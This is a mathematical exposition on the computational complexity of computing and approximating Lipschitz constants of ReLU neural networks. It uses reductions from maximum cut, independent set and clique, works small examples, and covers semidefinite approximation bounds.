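The first step of the proof is to write each unit as a maximization. $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$ is the largest value of $\lambda_ra_r^\top x$ over $0\le\lambda_r\le1$, attained at $\lambda_r=1$ when $a_r^\top x$ is positive and at $\lambda_r=0$ when it is negative. Adding up the units gives $f(x)=\max_{z\in Z}z^\top x$.

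Let $R$ be the largest 2-norm in $Z$. Take two inputs with $f(x)\ge f(y)$, and let $z$ be the point that attains the maximum for $x$. Since $f(y)\ge z^\top y$,

$$f(x)-f(y)\le z^\top(x-y)\le R\,\|x-y\|_2 ,$$

so the constant is at most $R$. Conversely, let $z_\star$ be a point of $Z$ with norm $R>0$, and let $u=z_\star/R$. Then $f(u)\ge z_\star^\top u=R$, while $f(0)=0$ and $u$ has length 1, so the constant is at least $R$. The second equality in the formula holds because the norm is convex and is therefore largest at a corner of the cube of $\lambda$'s.

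This argument requires neither general position nor a full-rank matrix. Infeasible patterns still produce points of the zonotope, but none lies farther from the origin than the farthest feasible gradient, so the all-patterns bound is always exact for networks with positive output weights. The same proof works for the other input norms if we measure the points of $Z$ in the dual norm, and Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, state the equivalence for every $p$ from 1 to infinity. They also point out that biases don't change the constant of such a network. Adding biases never lowers a network's constant, and here it cannot raise it because every gradient is still a subset sum.

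The formula fails when output weights are negative. In the running example, the longest subset sum of the signed weight vectors is the infeasible gradient (2, 0), whereas the true constant in the 2-norm is √2.

Finding the longest subset sum is an old problem called Longest Vector Sum. Das and colleagues list applications in clustering, signal processing and political analysis. If we knew the direction $u$ of the longest sum, we could simply take every vector with a positive component along $u$. Without the direction, building the subset step by step can fail. Given (−3, 0) and two copies of (2, 0), a method that starts from the longest vector stops at length 3 because adding either of the others shortens the sum, although those two add up to length 4. On a line there are only two directions to try, but the number of directions that select different subsets grows quickly with the number of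 inputs.

### A network built from a graph

The subset-sum formula leads to a self-contained proof of NP-hardness that uses only the weights 0, 1 and −1. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least $k$ is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP.

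Given a graph, we direct each edge arbitrarily. The network has one input $x_e$ per edge and one hidden unit per vertex. The unit for vertex $v$ has weight 1 on each edge that leaves $v$, weight −1 on each edge that enters $v$, and weight 0 on all other edges. The output is the sum of the units. We can think of $x_e$ as the quantity of goods shipped along edge $e$, with negative values for shipments in the reverse direction. Each unit then receives the net exports of its vertex, and the network outputs the total net exports of all the vertices that export more than they import.

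Let $s_v$ be 1 if the unit of vertex $v$ is on and 0 if it is off. An edge from $i$ to $j$ appears in only two units, so the corresponding entry of the gradient is

$$s_i-s_j .$$

This is 1 or −1 if the edge joins an "on" vertex to an "off" vertex, and 0 if both ends are in the same group. The nonzero entries of the gradient therefore correspond exactly to the edges of a cut. If the graph has at least one edge and its largest cut has size $c$, the constants are as follows.

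| Input norm | Norm of the gradient | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| infinity-norm | number of cut edges | $c$ |
| 2-norm | square root of the number of cut edges | $\sqrt{c}$ |
| 1-norm | largest absolute entry | 1 |

A single input attains all three values. It sends one unit along every edge of a largest cut, from the first group to the second, and nothing along the other edges. The output is $c$, and the input has size 1 in the infinity-norm, $\sqrt c$ in the 2-norm and $c$ in the 1-norm.

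For a triangle with edges directed from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, the network is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{12}+x_{13})+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{23}-x_{12})+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_{13}-x_{23}).$$

| Units on | Gradient | Edges cut | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | yes |
| 3 | (0, −1, −1) | 2 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | yes |
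| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, −1, 0) | 2 | yes |
| all | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |

The constants are 2, √2 and 1. No cut contains all three edges, because two of the three vertices must be in the same group. The two patterns are infeasible because one vertex's exports are another's imports, so the three net exports add up to zero and cannot be all positive or all negative. In any connected graph with $n$ vertices, the other $2^n-2$ patterns all occur.

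An algorithm for the infinity-norm or 2-norm constant would thus compute maximum cuts. For the 2-norm, the decision problem needs a rational threshold, and $\sqrt k$ may be irrational. But the squared constant is a whole number here, so any fraction between $\sqrt{k-1}$ and $\sqrt k$ separates graphs with a cut of size at least $k$ from those without one. The 1-norm constant is 1 for every graph, so proving hardness in the 1-norm requires a different construction with negative output weights.

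Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, had already linked the all-patterns bound to cuts. For the 2-norm, they observe that maximum cut is the special case in which the matrix of the quadratic form is the graph's Laplacian. The network above is an example of that case, since the dot products of its units' weight vectors are the entries of the Laplacian. For the infinity-norm, they use the cut norm of a matrix, which is the largest absolute value of the sum of the entries where any chosen set of rows meets any chosen set of columns. They build a network with one hidden layer whose all-patterns bound is twice the cut norm. Their construction also proves hardness for the exact constant, although they present it as a result about the bound, because all the output weights in the network are 1.

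One can also translate in the opposite direction, from networks to cuts. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) rewrites the largest 2-norm over a zonotope as a maximum cut in a graph with weighted edges. The graph has a vertex for each hidden unit and one extra vertex, numbered 0, with the vector $a_0=\sum_ra_r$. If the edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $-a_i^\top a_j$, then

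$$L_2(f)^2=\|a_0\|_2^2+\text{the largest total weight of a cut},$$

and the units on the same side as vertex 0 are the ones to switch on. In the two-unit example above, $\|a_0\|_2^2=2$ and the best cut, which separates the second unit from the rest, has weight 2. The squared constant is therefore 4, as before. So for networks with positive output weights, the 2-norm constant and the weighted maximum cut are closely related problems, and a program that solves one can help with the other.

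### Lower bounds have short proofs

A single gradient of length at least $L$ proves that the Lipschitz constant is at least $L$. If the output weights are positive, a 0/1 vector $s$ is enough to specify such a gradient. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana note that a computer can add up the vectors selected by $s$ and compare the squared length of the sum with $L^2$ in polynomial time. The question "is the constant at least $L$?" is therefore in NP, and since it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete.

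With mixed output weights, the witness must also be feasible, which a linear program can check. Froese and colleagues describe a witness that is shorter when there are few inputs. For a network with $d$ inputs, it lists $d+1$ corners of the region where the large gradient occurs, cut off by a big box if the region is unbounded. Each corner is specified by $d$ switching hyperplanes or sides of the box that meet there. The average of the corners is a point inside the region, so it is enough to check that the gradient at that point is large enough. For $n$ units, this witness takes on the order of $d^2\log(n+2d)$ bits, compared with $n$ bits for a full pattern.

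A single gradient cannot prove an upper bound, because the bound must hold in every region. Scaman and Virmaux ask, "is the constant at most $\ell$?" This question belongs to coNP, the class of yes/no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, since a gradient larger than $\ell$ proves that the answer is "no". Their problem is still NP-hard in the sense used so far, because swapping the yes and no answers of an algorithm for it would decide whether the constant exceeds $\ell$. Many textbooks use a stricter definition, which requires a translation that turns "yes" instances into "yes" instances. By that definition the problem is coNP-hard, and it could be NP-hard as well only if NP = coNP.

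Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no proof method gives short proofs of all correct upper bounds on Lipschitz constants. Suppose the largest cut of a graph with 100 vertices has 200 edges. A list of 100 zeros and ones, giving each vertex's group in this cut, proves that the constant of the graph's network in the infinity-norm is at least 200. Proving that it is at most 200 means ruling out every cut with more than 200 edges, and nobody knows a way to do this that is short for every graph. Some graphs do have short proofs. In a cycle of odd length, at least one edge must stay uncut, because a walk around the cycle switches groups an even number of times before returning to its start.

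This asymmetry makes safety harder to prove than sensitivity. One steep region is enough to show that a classifier is sensitive, but a guarantee that small input changes cannot alter the answer relies on the upper bound. Establishing the exact value requires both a gradient that attains it and a proof that no gradient exceeds it. Some upper bounds are easy to compute and have short proofs, but they can be loose. For the triangle network, the product of the layers' norms gives an upper bound of 3 on the 2-norm constant, whose true value is √2.

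### What this implies for trained networks

NP-hardness describes how the running time must grow on the worst networks as they get larger. It does not give a running time for any particular network, and many large instances are easy. If the graph is bipartite, meaning that some division of its vertices into two groups cuts every edge, a program can find that division quickly, and the constant in the infinity-norm is the number of edges. Maximum cut is also solvable in polynomial time for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Both hardness proofs use hand-picked weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether the weights that training produces lead to hard or easy instances.

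Hardness does not depend on the artificial-looking features of the graph networks, which have no biases and far more symmetry than a trained network would have. A graph network is not in general position, because its vertex vectors add up to zero, but adding small generic biases fixes this. Because the output weights are positive, these biases leave the Lipschitz constant unchanged, so finding it is as hard as before.

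Restricting the problem to inputs near a given point does not necessarily make it easier either. In a network without biases, scaling an input by a positive number leaves its activation pattern unchanged, so every ball around the origin contains inputs that attain each of the network's gradients, and the local constant there equals the global one. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that the 2-norm problem remains NP-complete on the unit ball even if every output weight is 1 and every hidden unit has integer weights, at most nine of them nonzero.

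The hard instances do need many inputs, because listing the regions takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs. A graph network has one input for every edge, so its input dimension grows with the graph.

The same maximization also appears in methods that only compute an upper bound. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) enclose all possible gradients of an image generator in a zonotope and then look for the largest norm in it. They show that this step is equivalent to the Grothendieck problem, which is to choose signs $x_i,y_j=\pm1$ that maximize $\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}x_iy_j$ for a given matrix $A$. Since that problem is NP-hard, they solve a linear relaxation instead and accept a looser bound. With one hidden layer, relaxing the problem need not loosen the bound much, since Wang and colleagues approximate the all-patterns bound to within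 a constant factor in polynomial time for both the infinity-norm and the 2-norm.

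## Can the constant be approximated in polynomial time?

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time estimator is off by an arbitrarily large ratio on some network with two hidden layers. For networks with one hidden layer and all-positive output weights, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of 1.26 in the 2-norm and 1.79 in the infinity-norm. If the output weights have mixed signs, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor, although a factor of $n+1$ for $n$ hidden units is easy to achieve.

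### Independent sets as gradients

An independent set in a graph is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Jordan and Dimakis turn a graph into a network with two hidden layers whose Lipschitz constant in the infinity-norm is the size of the graph's largest independent set. Even a crude estimate of that size is NP-hard to compute, so a crude estimate of the Lipschitz constant is too.

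The network has one input $x_i$ per vertex. A value near 1 means that the vertex is in the set, and a value near −1 means that it is not. The first hidden layer clips each input to the interval from −1 to 1, using two units per input:

$$\psi(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)-1.$$

This function has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat outside. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex. If vertex $i$ has the set of neighbours $N(i)$ and degree $d_i$ (the number of neighbours), its unit receives

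$$I_i(x)=\psi(x_i)-\sum_{j\in N(i)}\psi(x_j)-(d_i+1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as $1/(n+2)$. (The paper prints $d$ for $d_i$ here, although $d$ elsewhere means the number of inputs.) The output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(I_i(x))}{d_i+1}.$$

The first of the proof's three claims is that the vertices whose second-layer units are on form an independent set. Unit $i$ is on only if the $d_i+1$ terms $\psi(x_i)$ and $-\psi(x_j)$ sum to more than $d_i+1-\varepsilon$. No term exceeds 1, so each must be greater than $1-\varepsilon$. The input of vertex $i$ is then close to 1 or above it, and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1 or below it. The units of two adjacent vertices cannot both be on, because each would need its own vertex's input to be near 1 and the other's to be near −1. Jordan and Dimakis call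 such a labelling of a vertex and its neighbours a locally independent set, and they call several of them consistent if they agree wherever they overlap.

The second claim is that the units never cancel each other's contributions to the gradient. If $x_i$ is near 1, the only active unit that depends on it is unit $i$, whose value rises with $x_i$. If $x_i$ is near −1, the only units depending on it that can be active are those of neighbouring vertices, whose values all fall as $x_i$ rises. For values in between, no unit that depends on $x_i$ is active.

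The third claim is that the 1-norm of the gradient is at most the number of units that are on, and that some input attains this number. The quantity $I_i$ has at most $d_i+1$ nonzero derivatives, each 1 or −1, so after division by $d_i+1$ a unit that is on contributes at most 1. Equality holds for a given independent set when its members' inputs are $1-\varepsilon/(2n)$ and all other inputs are $-1+\varepsilon/(2n)$. No input is then in the flat part of $\psi$, every member's unit is on and contributes exactly 1, and the contributions don't cancel. So the largest 1-norm of the gradient, and hence the infinity-norm constant, equals the size of the largest independent set. The input that attains it lies in the cube from −1 to 1, so the local constant over that cube is as hard to estimate as the global one.

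For the path a–b–c, the network is

$$h=\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(\psi(a)-\psi(b)-2+\varepsilon)+\tfrac13\mathrm{ReLU}(\psi(b)-\psi(a)-\psi(c)-3+\varepsilon)+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(\psi(c)-\psi(b)-2+\varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon=1/2$, these inputs show all the possible combinations of active units:

| Input (a, b, c) | Units on | Gradient | Its 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.9) | a and c | (1/2, −1, 1/2) | 2 |
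| (0.9, −0.9, 0) | a | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, −0.9, 0.9) | c | (0, −1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| (−0.9, 0.9, −0.9) | b | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The largest independent set is {a, c}, and the constant is 2. Moving from (0.9, −0.9, 0.9) to (1, −1, 1) changes each input by 0.1 and raises the output from 0.3 to 0.5.

The clipping is essential because, without it, a single extreme input could outweigh the others. For example, at (3, 0, −10), the unclipped units of a and b would both be on, although a and b are adjacent.

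The same network does not work for the 1-norm constant, which is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. In a graph without edges every entry is at most 1, however many vertices there are. Jordan and Dimakis therefore add one more input $x_{n+1}$, which every second-layer unit receives with weight $d_i+1$ after clipping, and raise each unit's threshold to match. With $I_i$ as above, unit $i$ now receives

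$$I_i(x)+(d_i+1)\,\psi(x_{n+1})-(d_i+1-\varepsilon).$$

They divide unit $i$'s output by $2(d_i+1)$. Each active unit then adds exactly 1/2 to the derivative with respect to $x_{n+1}$, and no other entry of the gradient can be larger than that derivative. For the path, the best gradient is (1/4, −1/2, 1/4, 1). The constant is half the size of the largest independent set. The paper gives the full size, but a fixed factor of 2 doesn't change the conclusion.

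### How large a factor this rules out

In 2006 David Zuckerman proved that, for every $c>0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with an independent set of size $n^{1-c}$ from graphs with no independent set larger than $n^{c}$. An algorithm whose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was always within a factor of $n^{1-2c}$ of the true value would distinguish the two cases. The network has $n$ or $n+1$ inputs, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

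This applies to algorithms that err in only one direction, such as those that compute certified upper bounds. If answers may err in either direction, the reduction excludes only factors up to about $\sqrt n$. The infinity-norm constants of these networks lie between 1 and $n$, so always answering $\sqrt n$ is correct to within a factor of $\sqrt n$.

Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem under ETH, but their proof uses this assumption only through the result they cite on independent sets. Zuckerman's version of that result assumes only P ≠ NP.

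A second correction concerns $d$, which is the number of inputs in the theorem but the encoding size of the network in the accompanying text. Froese and colleagues repeat the encoding-size version, which the construction does not prove. Even if only the nonzero weights are stored, the network's size grows with the number of vertices plus the number of edges. A dense graph has on the order of $n^2$ edges, so a factor of nearly $n$ is only about the square root of the encoding size.

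Choosing sparser graphs does not help. In a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, repeatedly picking a vertex of lowest degree and deleting its neighbours produces an independent set of at least $n/(1+2m/n)$ vertices. This set is within a factor of $\sqrt{2m}+1$ of the largest. A reduction from independent set that keeps the network about as large as the graph therefore cannot rule out approximation factors greater than roughly the square root of the encoding size. The claim about encoding size is still true, because a different reduction rules out every factor.

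### Two hidden layers: no factor at all

An estimate with a finite approximation factor must be 0 when the true constant is 0, and positive otherwise. Such an estimate therefore shows whether the network computes a constant function, which is NP-hard to decide for networks with two hidden layers.

The proof goes back to Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They start from Positive Cut, the problem of deciding whether a graph with positive and negative integer edge weights has a cut of positive total weight. It is NP-complete, by a reduction from finding the densest cut. Suppose we want to know whether some division of a graph's vertices has edges between more than a fraction $r$ of the pairs it separates. We give every pair of vertices the weight $1-r$ if an edge joins them and $-r$ if not, then multiply these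 weights by the denominator of $r$ to get integers. A cut then has positive weight exactly when its density exceeds $r$.

The corresponding network with one hidden layer has one input per vertex and two units per edge:

$$g(x)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}w_{ij}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}w_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|.$$

If the inputs are 1 on one side of a cut and 0 on the other, $g$ equals the weight of the cut. For any other input $x$, as a threshold $t$ moves from the smallest coordinate to the largest, the vertices with $x_i>t$ form one side of a cut. An edge between $i$ and $j$ is in the cut while $t$ is between $x_i$ and $x_j$, an interval of length $|x_i-x_j|$. So $g(x)$ is the sum of the weights of these cuts, each multiplied by the length of the interval of $t$ that produces it. If no cut has positive weight, $g$ is never positive.

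Adding a second hidden layer with a single unit gives a network that computes $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(g(x))$. If some cut has positive weight, $F$ is positive somewhere and its Lipschitz constant is positive. Otherwise the last unit never activates, and the constant is 0 in every norm. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor is therefore NP-hard, even for a factor that grows with the size of the network (Froese and colleagues, 2026, Corollary 7.1). The same kind of distinction between zero and positive values makes a network's largest output hard to approximate. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) rules out constant-factor approximations for that problem.

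A triangle is enough to show how abruptly the constant changes. Let

$$F(a,b,c)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2|a-b|-3|b-c|-(2-\delta)|a-c|\big).$$

For $\delta=0$ the triangle inequality implies that the expression in brackets is never positive, so the constant is 0. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, separating $a$ from the other two gives a cut of weight $\delta$. When $a>b>c$ and the last unit is on, the gradient is $(\delta,\,-5,\,5-\delta)$, whose 1-norm is 10. No gradient of this network has a larger 1-norm, so the infinity-norm constant jumps from 0 to 10. For tiny $\delta$ this gradient occurs only in a thin region where $b$ is barely above $c$, and random sampling will probably miss it.

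The difficulty remains even if we exclude constant networks, such as those that always output zero. Suppose we add a new input $z$, pass it through both layers, and let the output be $K\,F(x)+z$ for a large integer $K$. This function is never constant. If no cut has positive weight, its Lipschitz constant is 1 in every norm. If some cut does, the gradient of $F$ has a nonzero integer entry somewhere, and the constant is at least $K$. Writing down $K$ takes only about $\log K$ bits, so $K$ can be exponentially large in the size of the graph. Allowing additive error does not help either, since an estimate with an error of nearly $K/2$ still distinguishes 1 from $K$.

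### One hidden layer with mixed signs

This argument relies on not knowing whether the last unit is ever on. But with one hidden layer, every unit with a nonzero weight vector switches somewhere, and Froese and colleagues show how to test for the zero function in polynomial time. The test is easy because crossing a switching hyperplane $H$ changes the gradient by the same vector $J_H$ everywhere on $H$. For a single unit, $J_H$ is its incoming weight vector times its output weight. If several units share a hyperplane, their contributions add up and may cancel. The function is constant exactly when every $J_H$ is zero and the gradient is zero on any one region.

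An elementary extension of this test gives an approximation guarantee. Let $s$ be the sum of all incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. On a region $C$ the gradient is

$$a_C=\tfrac12\Big(s+\sum_H\sigma_HJ_H\Big),$$

where $\sigma_H$ is 1 or −1 depending on the side of $H$ on which the region lies. By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$U=\tfrac12\Big(\|s\|+\sum_H\|J_H\|\Big),$$

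with the norm in which one measures the gradient. Conversely, two regions on opposite sides of the same piece of $H$ have gradients that differ by $J_H$, so at least one of those gradients has norm $\|J_H\|/2$ or more. Two regions far out in opposite directions have gradients that add up to $s$, so at least one of those has norm $\|s\|/2$ or more. The constant is therefore at least half the largest of the numbers that make up $U$. There are at most $n+1$ of them, so $U$ is too large by a factor of at most $n+1$.

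For the running example from the first section, $U$ is 3 in the infinity-norm, about 2.41 in the 2-norm and 2 in the 1-norm. In each norm, $U$ lies between the exact constant and the product of the layers' norms.

The hardness proof for one hidden layer in the 2026 paper of Froese and colleagues does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation factor much better than $n+1$. The proof reduces the problem of deciding whether a graph has a clique of size $k$ to distinguishing Lipschitz constants of at least $8T^2$ from constants of at most $8T^2-8$, where $T=k+k(k-1)/2$. For $k=10$, these bounds are 24,200 and 24,192, which differ by 0.03 per cent.

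One device from that proof does more when combined with a different problem. Suppose we want to satisfy as many as possible of $p$ linear equations $a_i^\top x=b_i$ with integer coefficients. Choose a vector $v$ with $a_i^\top v\neq0$ for every $i$, and rescale the equations so that $a_i^\top v=1$. Give each equation two units that form a ramp:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i^\top x-b_i+\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i^\top x-b_i-\delta).$$

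The ramp has a nonzero slope only where the equation holds to within $\delta$. We add an input $y$ and replace $x$ by $x+Tyv$ for a large number $T$. Each ramp with nonzero slope at the input then adds exactly $T$ to the derivative with respect to $y$, and for large $T$ the rest of the gradient is negligible. If $\delta$ is small enough, equations that all hold to within $\delta$ at the same point also have a common exact solution. The Lipschitz constant in every norm is then close to $T$ times the largest number of equations that have a common solution.

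Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann proved in 1995 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates that number within a factor of $p^{\epsilon}$, for some fixed $\epsilon>0$. The network has $2p$ hidden units, so under the same assumption, the best approximation factor achievable in polynomial time for mixed signs grows at least as fast as some small power of the number of units. It grows at most linearly, since the simple bound $U$ achieves a linear factor.

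### Constant factors when the output weights are positive

The equations network is hard because its output weights cancel unless the input lies in exactly the right place. If all output weights are positive, the all-patterns bound equals the Lipschitz constant, by the zonotope formula in the previous section. Wang and colleagues approximate the all-patterns bound for any network with one hidden layer, so they also approximate the Lipschitz constant when all output weights are positive.

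For the 2-norm, let $a_r$ be the incoming weight vector of unit $r$ times its output weight, and let $M$ be the matrix of dot products $a_r^\top a_q$. The square of the all-patterns bound is the largest value of $\sum_{r,q}M_{rq}s_rs_q$ when every $s_r$ is 0 or 1. To work with signs instead, one writes $s_r=(1+t_0t_r)/2$, where $t_0,\dots,t_n$ are each 1 or −1. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac14\sum_{r,q=0}^{n}\hat M_{rq}\,t_rt_q$$

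for a slightly larger matrix $\hat M$, which is positive semidefinite, meaning that this sum is never negative for any real numbers $t_r$. Now replace every sign $t_r$ by a vector $v_r$ of length 1 and every product $t_rt_q$ by the dot product $v_r^\top v_q$. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired precision. Its optimum is an upper bound, because signs are vectors of length 1 in one dimension.

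The bound is too large by a factor of at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$, because the vectors can be turned back into signs. To do this, one cuts the space with a random hyperplane through the origin and sets $t_r=1$ for vectors on one side and $t_r=-1$ for those on the other. The average value of $t_rt_q$ is then $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(v_r^\top v_q)$. Since $\hat M$ is positive semidefinite and the power series of $\arcsin z-z$ has no negative coefficients, replacing each arcsine by its argument cannot increase the sum. The random signs therefore achieve on average at least $2/\pi$ of the program's optimum, and some choice of signs does at least as well as the average. Yurii Nesterov published this analysis in 1998. It follows that the program overestimates the square by a factor of at most $\pi/2$, and taking the square root gives the factor for the bound.

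The triangle network of the previous section has a Lipschitz constant of √2 ≈ 1.41 in the 2-norm. The program's best three vectors for this network point 120 degrees apart in a plane and give an upper bound of exactly 1.5.

For the infinity-norm, the gradient's 1-norm is a maximum over signs, one for each input. The problem then has two groups of signs, and the matrix coupling them is no longer positive semidefinite, so the arcsine argument fails. Grothendieck's inequality instead guarantees that the corresponding program overestimates the maximum by a factor of at most $K_G$, a constant less than 1.783. On a network with 16 hidden units that Wang and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the program gave 185.18, and trying every activation pattern gave 175.24. Sampling 200,000 inputs also found a gradient of norm 175.24, so the all-patterns bound was the true constant for this network.

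These factors are close to the best possible. Johan Håstad proved that approximating maximum cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. Through the maximum-cut network, the same holds for the infinity-norm constant, and for the 2-norm constant with the factor $\sqrt{17/16}\approx1.03$. The function $\sum_r|a_r^\top x|$, which a network with two units per term and positive output weights computes, gives a stronger bound for the 2-norm. Its 2-norm constant is the largest length of $\sum_r t_ra_r$ over all choices of signs $t_r$. As Wang and colleagues point out, Briët, Regev and Saket showed in 2017 that approximating this length within any factor below $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ is NP-hard. For the infinity-norm, a 2009 theorem by Raghavendra and Steurer rules out every factor below $K_G$, assuming the unique games conjecture. This conjecture concerns the hardness of approximating certain constraint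 problems and is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

### Why the guarantees do not contradict the impossibility

For networks with mixed signs, the semidefinite program still approximates the all-patterns bound within the same constants, but that bound may be far from the Lipschitz constant. In the network built from linear equations, the bound counts all $p$ ramps as if one input could lie on every ramp at once, even if only a few equations have a common solution. With two hidden layers, the ratio of the bound to the true constant can be infinite. For the triangle function $F$, the all-patterns bound in the infinity-norm is 10 for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, because it includes patterns in which the last unit is on. This is exact when $\delta$ is positive, but at $\delta=0$ the true constant is 0. Wang and colleagues extend their infinity-norm program to deeper networks, where it still gives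 an upper bound, but they prove no approximation factor for that case.

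## Which norms are hardest, and when does a low input dimension help?

The exact Lipschitz constant of a general ReLU network is hard to compute in every input norm, even with one hidden layer. If all output weights are nonnegative, the difficulty depends on the norm. One pass over the weights gives the constant in the 1-norm, and about $2^d$ passes give it in the infinity-norm, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The 2-norm is the hardest of the three. Known exact methods for it need about $n^{d-1}$ steps for $n$ hidden units, and proofs from 2026 make it very unlikely that any method can avoid having $d$ in the exponent of $n$.

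In the table, "W[1]-hard" refers to $d$ as the parameter. For a linear map, $n$ is the number of outputs.

| Function | 1-norm | 2-norm | infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, any output weights | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, W[1]-hard |
| One hidden layer, nonnegative output weights | about $nd$ steps | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, about $2^d nd$ steps |
| Linear map, same norm for outputs | easy | easy | easy |
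| Linear map, 1-norm for outputs | easy | NP-hard, W[1]-hard | NP-hard, about $2^d nd$ steps |

### Finding a clique with few inputs

The maximum-cut network has one input per edge of the graph, so it doesn't establish hardness for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues use only $k+1$ inputs to encode the problem of finding a clique with exactly one vertex of each colour in a graph whose vertices have $k$ colours. This problem is W[1]-hard in $k$.

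The network has one input $x_c$ for each colour, and its value selects a vertex. Each vertex gets its own positive integer from a Sidon set, a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 in which no two pairs have the same sum. For each colour, the hidden units form a function of $x_c$ that is zero except for a narrow spike around each vertex number of that colour. Each spike rises from 0 to 1 with slope 8 and falls back with slope −8, all within 1/8 of the vertex number. For each pair of colours, another function depends on the sum of the two inputs. It has a spike with slopes 4 and −4 wherever that sum is within 1/4 of the total of an edge's two vertex numbers.

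If two inputs each lie within 1/8 of a vertex number, their sum lies within 1/4 of the sum of those two numbers. The edge function is then nonzero exactly when the vertices are adjacent. Numbering the vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 would not work, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, so an edge between vertices 1 and 4 would also count as an edge between 2 and 3.

There are $T=k+k(k-1)/2$ vertex and edge functions, and they can all be nonzero at one input only if the graph has the clique. To make the gradient reflect this, Froese and colleagues add an input $y$ and replace every $x_c$ by $x_c+Ty$, as in the network of linear equations in the previous section. A rising vertex function then adds $8T$ to the derivative with respect to $y$. A rising edge function adds $4\cdot 2T=8T$, since both of its inputs change with $y$. If the graph has the clique, all $T$ functions are rising at some input, and the derivative there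 is $8T^2$.

Without a clique, at least one function is flat at every input. Each of the others contributes a vector of norm at most $8(T+1)$, so the gradient norm is at most

$$8(T+1)(T-1)=8T^2-8 .$$

The gap is the same in every norm because almost the whole gradient lies in the coordinate of $y$, and all the norms give the same value for a vector with a single nonzero entry. The construction takes polynomial time, so it also proves NP-hardness for every $p$, which Scaman and Virmaux had proved only for the 2-norm. Requiring sparse or small weights does not make the problem easier, since each hidden unit in this network has only a few nonzero weights, all of modest size.

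### Convex networks and the corners of the unit ball

A network whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative computes a convex function. Such input-convex networks are used in optimal control and optimal transport, partly because convex functions are easy to minimize. The clique network is not input-convex, since a spike needs a unit with a negative output weight.

For a convex network with one hidden layer, the constant is the largest dual norm in the zonotope $Z$ of the weight vectors. Since the dual norm is itself a maximum over the unit ball, we can swap the order of the two maxima:

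$$L_p(f)=\max_{z\in Z}\ \max_{\|x\|_p\le1}z^\top x=\max_{\|x\|_p\le1}f_0(x),$$

where $f_0$ is the same network with its biases set to zero. So the Lipschitz constant is the largest output of $f_0$ on the unit ball. A convex function on a ball is largest at an extreme point, and the number of extreme points depends on the norm. The ball of the 1-norm has $2d$ corners, one in each direction along each axis. The ball of the infinity-norm is a cube with $2^d$ corners. The Euclidean ball is round, so every point on its surface is extreme.

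For the network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the outputs at the corners of the 1-norm unit ball, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), are 2, 0, 2 and 1, so the constant in the 1-norm is 2. At the corners of the infinity-norm unit ball, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the constant in the infinity-norm is 3. In the 2-norm the constant is √5, which the network attains in the direction (1, 2), but we can't identify that direction from the shape of the unit disc.

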